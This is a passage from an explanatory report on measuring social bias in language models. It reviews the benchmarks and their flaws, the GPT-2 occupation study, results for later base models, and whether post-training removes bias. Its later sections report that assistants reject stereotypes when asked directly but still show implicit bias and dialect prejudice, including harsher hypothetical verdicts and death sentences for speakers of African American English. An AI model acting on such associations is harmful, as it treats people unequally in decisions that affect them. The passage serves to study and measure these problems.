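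Awkward wording may not cancel out over the 1,508 pairs, as random flaws largely would. Crowdworkers wrote the sentence about the disadvantaged group first and then edited a copy, so the awkward wording tends to be in the copy. In 85% of the pairs, the copy is the less stereotypical sentence, which would push scores above 50%. In the other 218 pairs, the original goes against a stereotype, so the effect should be reversed. All three models that Nangia and colleagues tested scored lower on those pairs, although the subject matter could also explain that. One of the models, ALBERT, still scored 63.3% on them, so awkward editing can't account for the whole preference.

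Both datasets also reflect the United States, where all the writers lived. Even the basic idea of the gender tests is hard to apply to languages with grammatical gender. Many such languages have separate male and female words for a profession, as Delobelle and colleagues note, so a strong link between "she" and the female form is just correct grammar.

Researchers also disagree about what score an unbiased model should get. Nadeem and colleagues want stereotypes and anti-stereotypes to be equally likely, because they think any overgeneralised belief about a group can hurt it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes an unbiased model as one that gives the stereotypical CrowS-Pairs sentence an equal or lower probability than its counterpart. By that standard a score of 20% is fine, but the creators of both datasets would consider it a strong bias towards anti-stereotypes.

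Sharma, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models*, tested DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT. It scored 52.59% on CrowS-Pairs, which is almost ideal, and 21.65% on the next-sentence items of StereoSet. DeBERTa has no component for judging whether one sentence follows another, so they had to train one on Wikipedia, and the StereoSet score therefore doesn't describe the model as downloaded. They suspect that this training contributed to the result.

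### Counting completions

A more direct method is to compare how the model completes sentences about different groups, as Kirk and colleagues did with GPT-2. The researcher needs a template ("The woman worked as …"), a list of groups and a way to score the completions. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, in *Pipelines for Social Bias Testing of Large Language Models*, describe two ways of scoring. A researcher can look for words from a fixed list, such as insults, or use a second model to classify each completion as hateful or as positive or negative in tone. They expect classifiers to be easier to use and more accurate. But a classifier can also be biased. If it rates any sentence that mentions Muslims as more hostile, it will label harmless completions as hostile.

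For models that fill in blanks, DisCo compares the top three predictions for men and women and counts how many differ. BERT's job predictions show the measure's limits. In the uncased version, the top three for the man and the woman share no words, but they include "waiter" and "waitress", which are the same job. A later variant of DisCo keeps only predictions with a probability above 10%. Under that rule, all three of the woman's jobs would remain and none of the man's.

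Kurita and colleagues measure the link between a job and a pronoun, and correct for how common the pronoun is. They take the model's probability of "he" in "… is a programmer" and divide it by its probability of "he" when the job is hidden too. They do the same for "she" and subtract the logarithms:

log(*P*(he | programmer) / *P*(he)) − log(*P*(she | programmer) / *P*(she))

A model might assign "he" a probability of 0.60 with the job visible and 0.40 with it hidden, and "she" 0.10 with the job visible and 0.20 with it hidden. The score is then log(0.60 / 0.40) − log(0.10 / 0.20), or 1.10 with natural logarithms. Without the correction, it would be log(0.60 / 0.10), or 1.79. The difference of 0.69 comes from the model's general preference for "he".

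Whether to remove that preference from the score is a question of norms. Delobelle and colleagues mention an earlier study that instead counted a Dutch model's general preference for male pronouns as the bias. The corrected score isolates what the model has learned about programmers, but a person who runs the model as downloaded gets the uncorrected output, in which "he" is six times as likely as "she".

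Like SEAT, all of these measures depend on the template, and a list of insults can only detect the insults its compilers thought to include. Nozza and colleagues describe a study that addressed this by taking its stereotypes from search engine suggestions for queries such as "Why are Asian parents so". They recommend using more than one test and warn, like May and colleagues, that a good score doesn't prove a model is unbiased.

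### Labels and search results

When a model sorts photographs or texts into categories, researchers can measure bias with the label rate, which is the share of each group's items that receive a given label. This requires items whose group is known, such as photographs of men and women. The label rate suits demeaning labels because no photograph of a person should be labelled "gorilla", so any difference in the rate between groups is a difference in harm.

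Error rates are more informative when a task has correct labels. In BiasInBios, a dataset that Delobelle and colleagues use, a model predicts people's professions from short biographies. The usual measure is the gap in true positive rates between men and women, such as the difference between the shares of male and female surgeons that the model correctly identifies. Researchers normally fine-tune a model for this task, but the same measure works for zero-shot classification.

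Equal error rates and equal label rates can conflict. If 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are doctors, a model that recognises 90% of the doctors of each sex and never labels anyone else a doctor will give the label to 18 women and 36 men. Its error rates are the same for both sexes, but men get the label twice as often. Which measure matters depends on what the labels are for, so a researcher has to choose between them before testing the model.

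The result also depends on the list of labels, as OpenAI found with CLIP, and on how people are grouped by race or gender. Annotators often assign these groups by appearance, and their mistakes make the measurement less accurate.

In search, the question is who appears near the top. A common measure is skew, the logarithm of a group's actual share of the first *k* results divided by the share it ought to have:

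skew = log(share in the top *k* / desired share)

If seven of the first ten pictures for "engineer" show men and the desired share is half, the skew is log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for men and log(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for women. A skew of zero means a group has exactly its desired share. If no women appear at all, the logarithm has no finite value and the software needs a special rule. A single query is weak evidence of bias, because if each picture were equally likely to show a man or a woman, seven or more of the ten would show men 17% of the time. A researcher therefore has to average over many queries.

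Choosing the desired share is a normative decision. If 70% of the pictures in the collection show men and the researcher uses that share as the standard, the same search has a skew of zero. Skew measured this way isolates the imbalance the model adds, while skew measured against a standard of one half describes the imbalance the user sees, whatever its cause.

### Paired audits

To measure bias in decisions about people, researchers borrow the paired audit from studies of human employers. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a well-known audit from 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried to reproduce this finding with WEAT by assuming that a name's closeness to pleasant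 words stands for an interview invitation. They found a strong association, with an effect size of 1.50, but no formula converts that into a number of interviews. A paired audit doesn't need the assumption because it tests the decision directly.

These are invented results for a model that receives 1,000 CVs, each under name A and under name B:

| | Yes with name B | No with name B |
|---|---|---|
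| Yes with name A | 380 | 50 |
| No with name A | 30 | 540 |

Name A gets an interview in 43% of cases and name B in 41%. Only the 80 CVs that got different answers for the two names carry information about bias. If the name made no difference, these would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The answer changed for 8% of the CVs, but the average gap is only two percentage points because some changes favoured A and others favoured B.

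Some of those changes may not be due to the name. Assistants usually pick their words at random, so the same CV with the same name can get a yes one time and a no the next. The researcher therefore has to submit some CVs twice unchanged to see how often the answer varies anyway. If the assistant compares two applicants in one request, the researcher should also swap their order, in case it favours whichever comes first. An audit of a model can be much more thorough than an audit of a company, because human employers would notice such repetition.

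The weak point is the signal used to indicate a person's group, since a name can suggest class, age or region as well as race, and a single pair of names may have its own peculiarities. Using many names for each group reduces the effect of those peculiarities, but it does not remove the effect of class if one group's names tend to sound poorer. A researcher can add other signals, such as a pronoun or membership of a student society, and check whether they lead to the same result.

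A paired audit also applies a narrow standard, that two people who differ only in group should get the same answer. Real applicants from different groups often differ in other ways too. If a model marks down anyone with a gap in employment, it will reject more mothers, but an audit that changes only the name will miss this difference because both versions of the CV have the same gap. To detect it, the researcher has to compare outcomes for real groups of applicants, as with label and error rates.

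### The case for realistic tests

Most tests on embeddings and short sentences, such as comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "women can't drive" and "men can't drive", don't resemble anything a user would do. In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues call such methods "trick tests" and propose RUTEd evaluations, short for realistic use and tangible effects. They applied three standard ways of scoring the link between gender and occupation to longer texts that people request, namely bedtime stories for children, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for learners of English. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on the realistic ones.

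Delobelle and colleagues reached a similar recommendation by comparing existing measures across five models that they fine-tuned on BiasInBios. CrowS-Pairs correlated only weakly with the gap between men and women in that task, while Tan and Celis's version of the association test correlated strongly. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Their abstract advises against embedding-based measures, but their conclusion makes an exception for Tan and Celis's. In both places they recommend testing the task itself, because that is where people gain or lose something.

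Realistic tests take longer to build, and somebody has to decide which uses are realistic. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write weaker letters of recommendation for women. The developer of a general model cannot test every use in advance, so an advantage of measuring bias at the point of use is that the user knows which task to test.

### Matching the measure to the use

For a user with a known task, the most informative measure is usually the one closest to the output that people will receive:

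| Use of the model | Suitable measure | What to decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Completing text | Completions counted by group, from prompts like the users' own | How to score a completion, and how many to collect |
| Searching with embeddings | Skew in the top results for real queries | The desired share of each group |
| Labelling images or texts | Label and error rates by group, with the actual list of labels | Whether equal labels or equal errors matter |
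| Deciding about people | Paired audit, plus outcomes for real groups | Which signals to change, and how often to repeat |

Association tests and sentence pairs don't appear in the table because nobody uses a model that way. But they are quick to run, and they can be run before anyone has settled on a task. Nozza and colleagues suggest treating them like the automatic checks that programmers run whenever code changes. Many programs download a model directly from Hugging Face, and its developer may have updated it without the user noticing. A jump in a CrowS-Pairs score from one version to the next would be a reason to repeat the slower tests, even if neither score is a good measure of bias by itself.

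## What biases do popular language models show when they complete text?

In May 2021, the smallest version of GPT-2 was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, with 526,000 downloads, about three times as many as the runner-up, XLNet. Kirk and colleagues chose it for that reason and had it complete the sentence "The [X] [Y] works as a …". Y was "man" or "woman", and X was an ethnicity, a religion, a sexuality, a political leaning or blank. This gave 28 prompts, such as "The Buddhist man works as a …". The model completed each one 7,000 times. Another 200 prompts began with a popular first name from one of five world regions. The model completed each of these 1,000 times, bringing the total to 396,000 completions.

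Using its default settings, the software drew each next word or word fragment from the 50 most likely options at a temperature of 1, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

A program from Stanford University then searched each completion for job titles. It found none in 10.6% of the sentences that named a group and 19.6% of those that used a first name, partly because it didn't recognise titles such as "volunteer". Kirk and colleagues counted "a waitress and a maid" as two jobs. They dropped jobs that appeared in fewer than 0.25% of completions, which left about 80% of the results. They counted "waiter" and "waitress" as different jobs, which makes the jobs of men and women look somewhat more different than they are.

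### Fewer jobs for women

When the prompt mentioned only gender, eight jobs made up half of the results for women, and 16 made up half for men. It took 43 jobs to cover 90% of the results for women and 66 for men. The most frequent jobs for women were waitress (14%), nurse (11%), maid (6%), receptionist (5%) and teacher (5%). For men they were security guard (8%), manager (5%), waiter (4%), janitor (4%) and mechanic (3%). More than 90% of the software engineers were men, and more than 90% of the prostitutes were women. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were split about evenly.

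XLNet showed the same pattern more strongly. Six jobs made up half of its results for women and nine made up half for men, and 27% of the women were maids. However, XLNet often returned no text, which may partly explain why its results were concentrated in fewer jobs.

A smaller run casts some doubt on the claim that GPT-2 gives women a narrower range of jobs. To test the effect of the settings, Kirk and colleagues collected 1,000 completions for each sex at each of several settings. At the default settings, the top five jobs made up 20.5% of the results for women and 17.3% for men, a much smaller gap than in the main run. Women also received more distinct jobs than men, 250 against 228. This may be because the main analysis leaves out rare jobs. The evidence that GPT-2 gives women a few stereotypical jobs too often is stronger than the evidence that it gives them a narrower range of jobs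 overall.

### Gender, ethnicity and religion together

A model might have a stereotype about Hispanic women that doesn't follow from its stereotypes about women and about Hispanic people. To look for such combinations, Kirk and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each common job within each category of X, 262 in all:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · woman + *γ* · group + *δ* · group · woman

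Here *p* is the probability that a completion names the job. "Woman" and "group" are 1 if the prompt mentions them and 0 otherwise, and each group in a category has its own *γ* and *δ*. Suppose "woman" multiplies the odds of "maid" by 10, and "Hispanic" multiplies the odds for men by 1.5. If the two effects simply multiply, the odds for "Hispanic woman" are 15 times those for "man". The last term, the interaction, measures any departure from this factor of 15.

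Gender made a statistically significant difference in 59% of the regressions on political leaning, 61% of those on religion and on sexuality, and 71% of those on ethnicity. Interactions were significant less often, from 16% of jobs for White women to 38% for Hispanic women. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some combined stereotypes are real. But with 7,000 completions per prompt, even a small difference can be significant, and the size of the effect is more informative. Kirk and colleagues measured it with a pseudo-*R*²:

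pseudo-*R*² = 1 − ln *L*(regression) / ln *L*(no predictors)

*L* is the likelihood of the observed completions, so the value is zero if the predictors don't help. Adding gender raised the value by 3.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, and adding the interactions raised it by only about 0.4 more. For most jobs, a person who knows what GPT-2 writes about women and about Hispanic men can predict fairly well what it writes about Hispanic women.

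GPT-2 gave 4% of Buddhist men the job of monk. Kirk and colleagues calculated that, to match this, each of the roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres in the United States would have to employ more than 70 monks. They offer an innocent explanation, that writers tend to call someone "a Buddhist man" when his religion matters to the story. A model trained on such text will overstate how many Buddhists have religious jobs.

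GPT-2's completions show much less stereotyping when the prompt identifies a person only by first name than when it uses "the woman". With first names, most of the difference between the jobs given to men and women disappeared, and writer, consultant and journalist were among the most frequent jobs for both sexes in nearly every region.

### Comparison with the American workforce

Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 exaggerates the existing division of labour between men and women. They matched 44 of the 50 jobs it mentioned most to official US statistics for 2019, then ranked the jobs by share of women in both GPT-2's output and the US data. The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.63. For two jobs picked at random, they agree about 81% of the time on which has the larger share of women.

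Within individual jobs, GPT-2's completions were less segregated by gender than the American workforce. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, its share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points above the real figure, and in jobs where more than three quarters are women, it was 6.5 points below. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, than about the usual case.

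GPT-2 concentrated women in a few jobs far more than the US labor market does. The five jobs it most often gave women accounted for 41% of them, while the five most common jobs among American women employ 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. (The study's text gives 10% for American men, but the five jobs it lists add up to 14%.) Official statistics divide work into 567 categories, which lowers any top-five share, but Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-2 still clustered women too much when they compared the same categories.

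These two results are compatible because one concerns the share of women who are nurses and the other concerns the share of nurses who are women. About 4% of American women are nurses. Suppose that 0.5% of men are, and that there are as many men as women. Women then make up 89% of nurses. If a model assigns nursing to 11% of women, as GPT-2 did, and to 2% of men, women make up 85% of its nurses. The gender balance among nurses is slightly more even in the model's output, although the share of women who are nurses is nearly three times as high.

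The comparison by ethnicity is weaker. Kirk and colleagues prompted GPT-2 equally often for every group, but the groups differ in size, so they multiplied each result by a correction factor:

factor = group's share of the workforce / group's share of the prompts

For gender alone, the correction factor is 1.06 for men and 0.94 for women, which makes little difference. If 10% of mechanics were women before the correction, 9% would be afterwards. For gender and ethnicity combined, the factor ranges from 0.24 for Asian women to 3.29 for White men. If a model ignored ethnicity and gave every group the same jobs, the correction would make it appear to predict that 6.5% of the workers in each job are Asian. That is the Asian share of the whole workforce, so the prediction would be roughly right for many jobs. Kirk and colleagues found the predictions most accurate for Asian and Black workers, the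 two smallest groups, as one would expect if the correction produced much of the match. They also had to assume that women make up the same proportion of workers in every ethnic group. The close match on ethnicity is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 has learned who does which job.

### Should a model mirror the workforce?

Kirk and colleagues think a language model should certainly not make occupational segregation worse, but they don't decide whether it should reflect the workforce or correct for it. One argument for reflecting it is that a model that gets workforce statistics wrong is inaccurate. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) argue that official figures offer a reliable standard for comparison, and that researchers should report both how equal and how realistic a model is.

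OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Kirk and colleagues defended having only American data by pointing out that half of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States. Touileb and colleagues used job statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. They hid the gendered word in sentences about each job, had the model predict it, and classed the job as female, male or balanced, where balanced means 45% to 55% of each sex. The normative score is the percentage of jobs the model treats as balanced. The descriptive score is the percentage it puts in the same class as the official figures.

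| Model (base size) and country | Normative score | Descriptive score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, US jobs | 17.3% | 43.3% |
| BERT, UK jobs | 18.1% | 35.3% |
| RoBERTa, US jobs | 0.2% | 42.8% |
| RoBERTa, UK jobs | 0.2% | 34.6% |

Every job that RoBERTa, Meta's retrained version of BERT, classed correctly was one that women dominate, so it would get the same descriptive score if it assigned every job to women. BERT seems about as realistic and was nearly as lopsided. The scores are also about eight points lower on the British list than on the American one, mostly because women dominate a smaller proportion of the British jobs. A descriptive score is only informative alongside separate results for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

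The case for correcting these biases is that stereotypes have consequences, and a model that repeats them to many users could help them persist. Kirk and colleagues note that industries dominated by women pay less than those dominated by men that need similar skills, and that stereotypes about "female-suited" work are one of the causes of segregation. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet also set equal preference as the ideal. But equal output can be inaccurate. A model that made half of all midwives men would mislead someone who wanted to know about midwives.

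A third position is that a general model has no correct gender ratio. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare a model with US labour statistics but say explicitly that it need not match them. This seems the most defensible view of a model with many uses, because one default cannot suit them all. An economist who generates an artificial population needs realistic proportions, while a publisher of careers booklets for schoolchildren may want equal numbers of male and female engineers.

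Some of GPT-2's output is objectionable whether models should reflect reality or treat men and women equally. It gives 41% of women one of five jobs, which is unrealistic and also unequal, because the top five jobs for men account for only 24%. The choice between these standards matters more for results within a single job, such as a share of women among mechanics that is higher than in reality but well below half.

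### BERT and its successors on sentence pairs

Most of the older results for models that fill in blanks come from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which measure how often a model rates a stereotype as more likely than its counterpart. Sharma and colleagues tested BERT and three later models that they chose largely for their download and citation counts. The CrowS-Pairs scores for RoBERTa and ALBERT, Google's compact variant of BERT, come from Nangia and colleagues.

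| Model | Year | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet, next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 64.1% | – |
| ALBERT | 2019 | 67.0% | – |
| DistilBERT | 2019 | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| ELECTRA | 2020 | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 2020 | 52.6% | 21.7% |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that newer models had generally improved on BERT. That conclusion depends on which models they chose, because RoBERTa and ALBERT also came out after BERT and both had higher scores.

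The improvement was also uneven across types of bias. DistilBERT, a version of BERT that is 40% smaller, scored 3.7 points lower than BERT overall but was almost as biased on religion, at 70.5% against 71.4%, a difference of one pair out of 105. On sexual orientation, it scored slightly higher than BERT.

DeBERTa's 52.6% is close enough to 50% to be chance, but it averages different tendencies. The model preferred the stereotype in 59.5% of pairs on sexual orientation and 56.0% on race, but only 43.5% on gender. The overall score may also partly reflect poor word prediction. On StereoSet, DeBERTa picked the meaningful option over the nonsensical one 80% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for the other three models. A caveat to these figures is that all the models except BERT needed an extra trained component for the next-sentence test.

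### Newer base models

Newer base models are not necessarily less biased. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. OLMo 2 1B, a 2025 model with about a billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, scored the stereotypical sentence higher in 58.8% of pairs, compared with 55.9% for Pythia 1B, a 2023 model of about the same size. These figures are not directly comparable with BERT's 60.5%, because Yahia and colleagues scored whole sentences, adjusted for length, instead of only the words that both sentences share. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the newer model may not be worse, but it shows no clear improvement.

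Yahia and colleagues also scored OLMo 2 before training, when its weights were still random. These are some of the results:

| Kind of bias | Before training | Released base model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| Race | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 78.5% |
| Social class and occupation | 47.4% | 69.5% |
| All pairs | 46.1% | 58.8% |

An untrained model, with random weights, scored 21% on religion even though it had learned no stereotypes, presumably because of features of the sentences such as their length. Judged against the usual neutral score of 50%, the released model leans slightly against religious stereotypes. But its preference for them is 26 points higher than the untrained model's, while its preference for gender stereotypes is only four points higher. Researchers who use this scoring method should therefore report the untrained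 score as well.

Most of the increase in OLMo 2's overall CrowS-Pairs score came in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was also quickly getting better at predicting words. Across 40 versions of the model saved during pretraining, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with a measure of how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. This gives little reason to expect a better base model to be less biased, unless its developer changes the training to reduce bias.

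Small differences between models' scores mean little. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Another 25 models had the same design and amount of training but different mixtures of text. Their scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, a spread about as wide as the gap between BERT and DeBERTa. On StereoSet, the same 25 models scored from 59.4% to 63.7%, so all of them preferred stereotypes on both tests.

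Recent models do no better on stereotypes from outside the United States. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested five of them on a dataset of African stereotypes, and they preferred the stereotype in 70% to 78% of cases. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which supports more than 140 languages according to the study, did so for every item about professions. Microsoft released one of the five, Phi-3 Mini, only as an assistant, so not all of this evidence is about base models.

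Multiple-choice questions are less suitable for testing base models. Yahia and colleagues found that the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question. This can bring their bias scores close to zero, even though they prefer stereotypes on sentence pairs. Assistants can answer multiple-choice questions almost perfectly, but *StereoTales* (2026) found more than 1,500 over-represented associations in the open-ended writing of 23 models.

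In the closest recent counterpart to the GPT-2 study, Gadhia and colleagues gave OLMo 3 7B a job and had it write about a person who does it, whereas the GPT-2 study gave a gender and asked for a job. The base model wrote 2,400 stories about 15 occupations, and a second model labeled the main character's gender. The second model was right 90.5% of the time on stories where the gender was known.

In nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check, the base model made the worker a woman more often than expected from 2025 US statistics. The exceptions were mainly jobs with very few women. GPT-2 had overstated the share of women mainly in jobs dominated by men. By contrast, *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the base model's family, under-represented women in all occupations, even compared with its training data. The methods differ, but these results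 suggest that the overall balance between men and women can vary greatly between models.

The ranking of jobs has changed much less. Across the base model and its three post-trained versions, Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds that a secretary was female were about eight times those for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. A model can therefore write about more women than workforce statistics predict and still associate carpentry with men.

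When the prompt stated the gender, the OLMo 3 base model's stories about men and women differed little. Those about women were slightly more varied in content and slightly more favourable to the main character. These stories can't show whether the model would write women into fewer kinds of jobs, as GPT-2 did, because the prompt already specified the job.

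## Does training a model to be a safe assistant remove these biases?

Gadhia and colleagues compared the OLMo 3 base model with its three post-trained versions and found that the ranking of jobs by gender hardly changed. This result covers one model and one kind of bias. Most people now use a model only after its developer has post-trained it. The wider evidence is that post-training greatly reduces the stereotypes a large assistant openly agrees with, but has much less effect on the associations it learned in pretraining.

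Post-training can only discourage a stereotype if the training signal penalizes it. Developers often get this signal from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons to score answers. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models score anti-stereotypical text higher for race and religion but stereotypical text higher for gender and profession. Averaging these results can make a reward model look neutral. An assistant trained on such scores could become less likely to stereotype by religion and more likely to stereotype by gender. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models also tend to give lower scores to text in African American English.

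### Explicit and implicit tests

An explicit test asks openly about a group and a stereotype. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did very well on such tests. When a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, report. An implicit test sets some other task and looks for a pattern in the answers. Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for this purpose. They gave assistants a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told them to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

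bias = share of family words given to Julia + share of career words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 0 is neutral, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical name.

Bai and colleagues found implicit bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight assistants. In one response they print, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast in seven assistants, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Neither study compared an assistant with its base model, so neither can show what post-training did.

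### Llama 3 before and after

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining and differ only in post-training. The study used 9,232 prompts that combined the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant traits, phrases about guilt or innocence, and weapons or harmless objects. In the implicit prompts, the model had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the explicit prompts, which were matched to the implicit ones in length and wording, the model had to say how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

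| Test of Llama 3 70B | Base model | Assistant | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the link between "black" and negative words | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, with a prefix that marks the words as colours | – | 93.6% | 50% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% | 50% |

After post-training, the model rejected nearly all the explicit statements, yet it paired "black" with negative words far more consistently than before. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model treating "black" in a bare word list as a colour. Because it misses the possible reference to race, its training against racial stereotypes has no effect.

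The researchers tested this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B using activation patching. While a model processes a text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word. The researchers recorded the activations for "black" and "white" during the association task. They then asked the model whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and inserted the recorded activations at the blank. The "race-blind score" measures how much more this raised the probability of "color" than of "race". For the assistant the score was 0.188, almost the same as when the words were explicitly identified as colours in the prompt (0.189). With racial names it was −0.345, a clear shift towards race. The base model stayed close to zero in all three cases.

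If the explanation is right, getting the assistant to process "black" and "white" as races should reduce the bias, and it did. The 8B assistant paired "black" with negative words 97.3% of the time. Inserting activations recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered this to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the two words as races lowered it to about 42%. But the example answers also discussed racial disparities, so the fine-tuning may also have taught the assistant general caution about race.

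With names, the assistant leaned slightly the other way, which limits the finding considerably because a name like DeShawn is a much better signal of a person's race than the word "black" in a list. English also has many negative uses of "black" that have nothing to do with people, such as "a black mood". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. By that standard 91.4% is a strong bias, but it isn't evidence that the assistant treats Black people worse.

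The two sizes of model also behave differently. The evidence for the explanation came from the 8B model, but its assistant version still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it doesn't show the contrast being explained. Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could also come from better instruction following. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and haphazard answers pull a score towards 50%. When random word choice is switched off, as it was here, an assistant that follows the instruction every time can turn a mild preference into a nearly unanimous one.

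### What changes inside the model

Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to paired sentences, a method that needs no instructions. In versions of OLMo 2 with up to 13 billion weights, the overall preference for stereotypes stayed about the same through all stages of post-training. They also compared small base models from three families with the assistants trained from them. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three. Before and after post-training, the preference was strongest for gender, then profession, then race.

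Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching, but between a base model and its assistant version. They disrupted the word for the group in a sentence, which weakened the preference for the stereotype, and then restored that preference with activations from the other version. The base model's activations worked about as well in the assistant as the assistant's own, and vice versa. Post-training therefore seems to leave the stored association largely intact, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

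This seems to conflict with the change Sun and colleagues found in how Llama 3 represents "black". The prompts may explain the difference, since a full sentence, unlike a word list, usually makes clear that it is about people.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found similar stability in how much expertise models display when a prompt mentions a demographic group. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order. One exception was Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose score for White people fell.

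### Prejudice against dialects

A dialect can signal race even when the text doesn't mention race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One set had 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt like "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" between the two dialects.

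All the models associated African American English with negative traits. The adjectives agreed best with those that white American students chose for African Americans in 1933, in the first of a series of studies of racial stereotypes. Other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and deliberately garbled text didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't explain it. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English in 68.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 62.1%. For murder, they sentenced speakers of African American English to death in 27.7% of cases and speakers of standard English in 22.8%.

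Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, rating the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect differed, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between open and dialect stereotypes therefore widened because the open ones became more positive, with no clear change in the dialect ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Llama 3 because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback.

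The prejudice has also turned up in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The assistants rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. For "articulation", they favoured standard English with a medium effect size of 0.59 to 0.69. For "determination", the effect size was below 0.2. When the assistants were shown both tweets in a pair at once, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

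Some of this is a judgment about grammar rather than prejudice about speakers. The models were prompted to rate the tweet's content, and a grader who equates articulate writing with standard grammar would rate the dialect lower without any belief about the person. Lower ratings for intelligence and politeness are harder to justify, because the two tweets have the same meaning.

Contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect made the bias worse, mainly when the assistants compared two tweets. With one tweet at a time, the label reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek. Hofmann and colleagues also used a different label, naming a racial group rather than a way of writing. Developers may well have trained assistants to speak well of African Americans without training them to respect African American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against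 Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) documents dialect bias in German as well.

### Seven tasks, seven answers

If post-training only teaches an assistant to recognise certain questions, its bias should depend heavily on the form of the question. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested this with about 45,000 prompts on seven assistants, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias: gender, race, religion, caste, class, health, accent, country and political party. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the assistant made the stereotypical choice.

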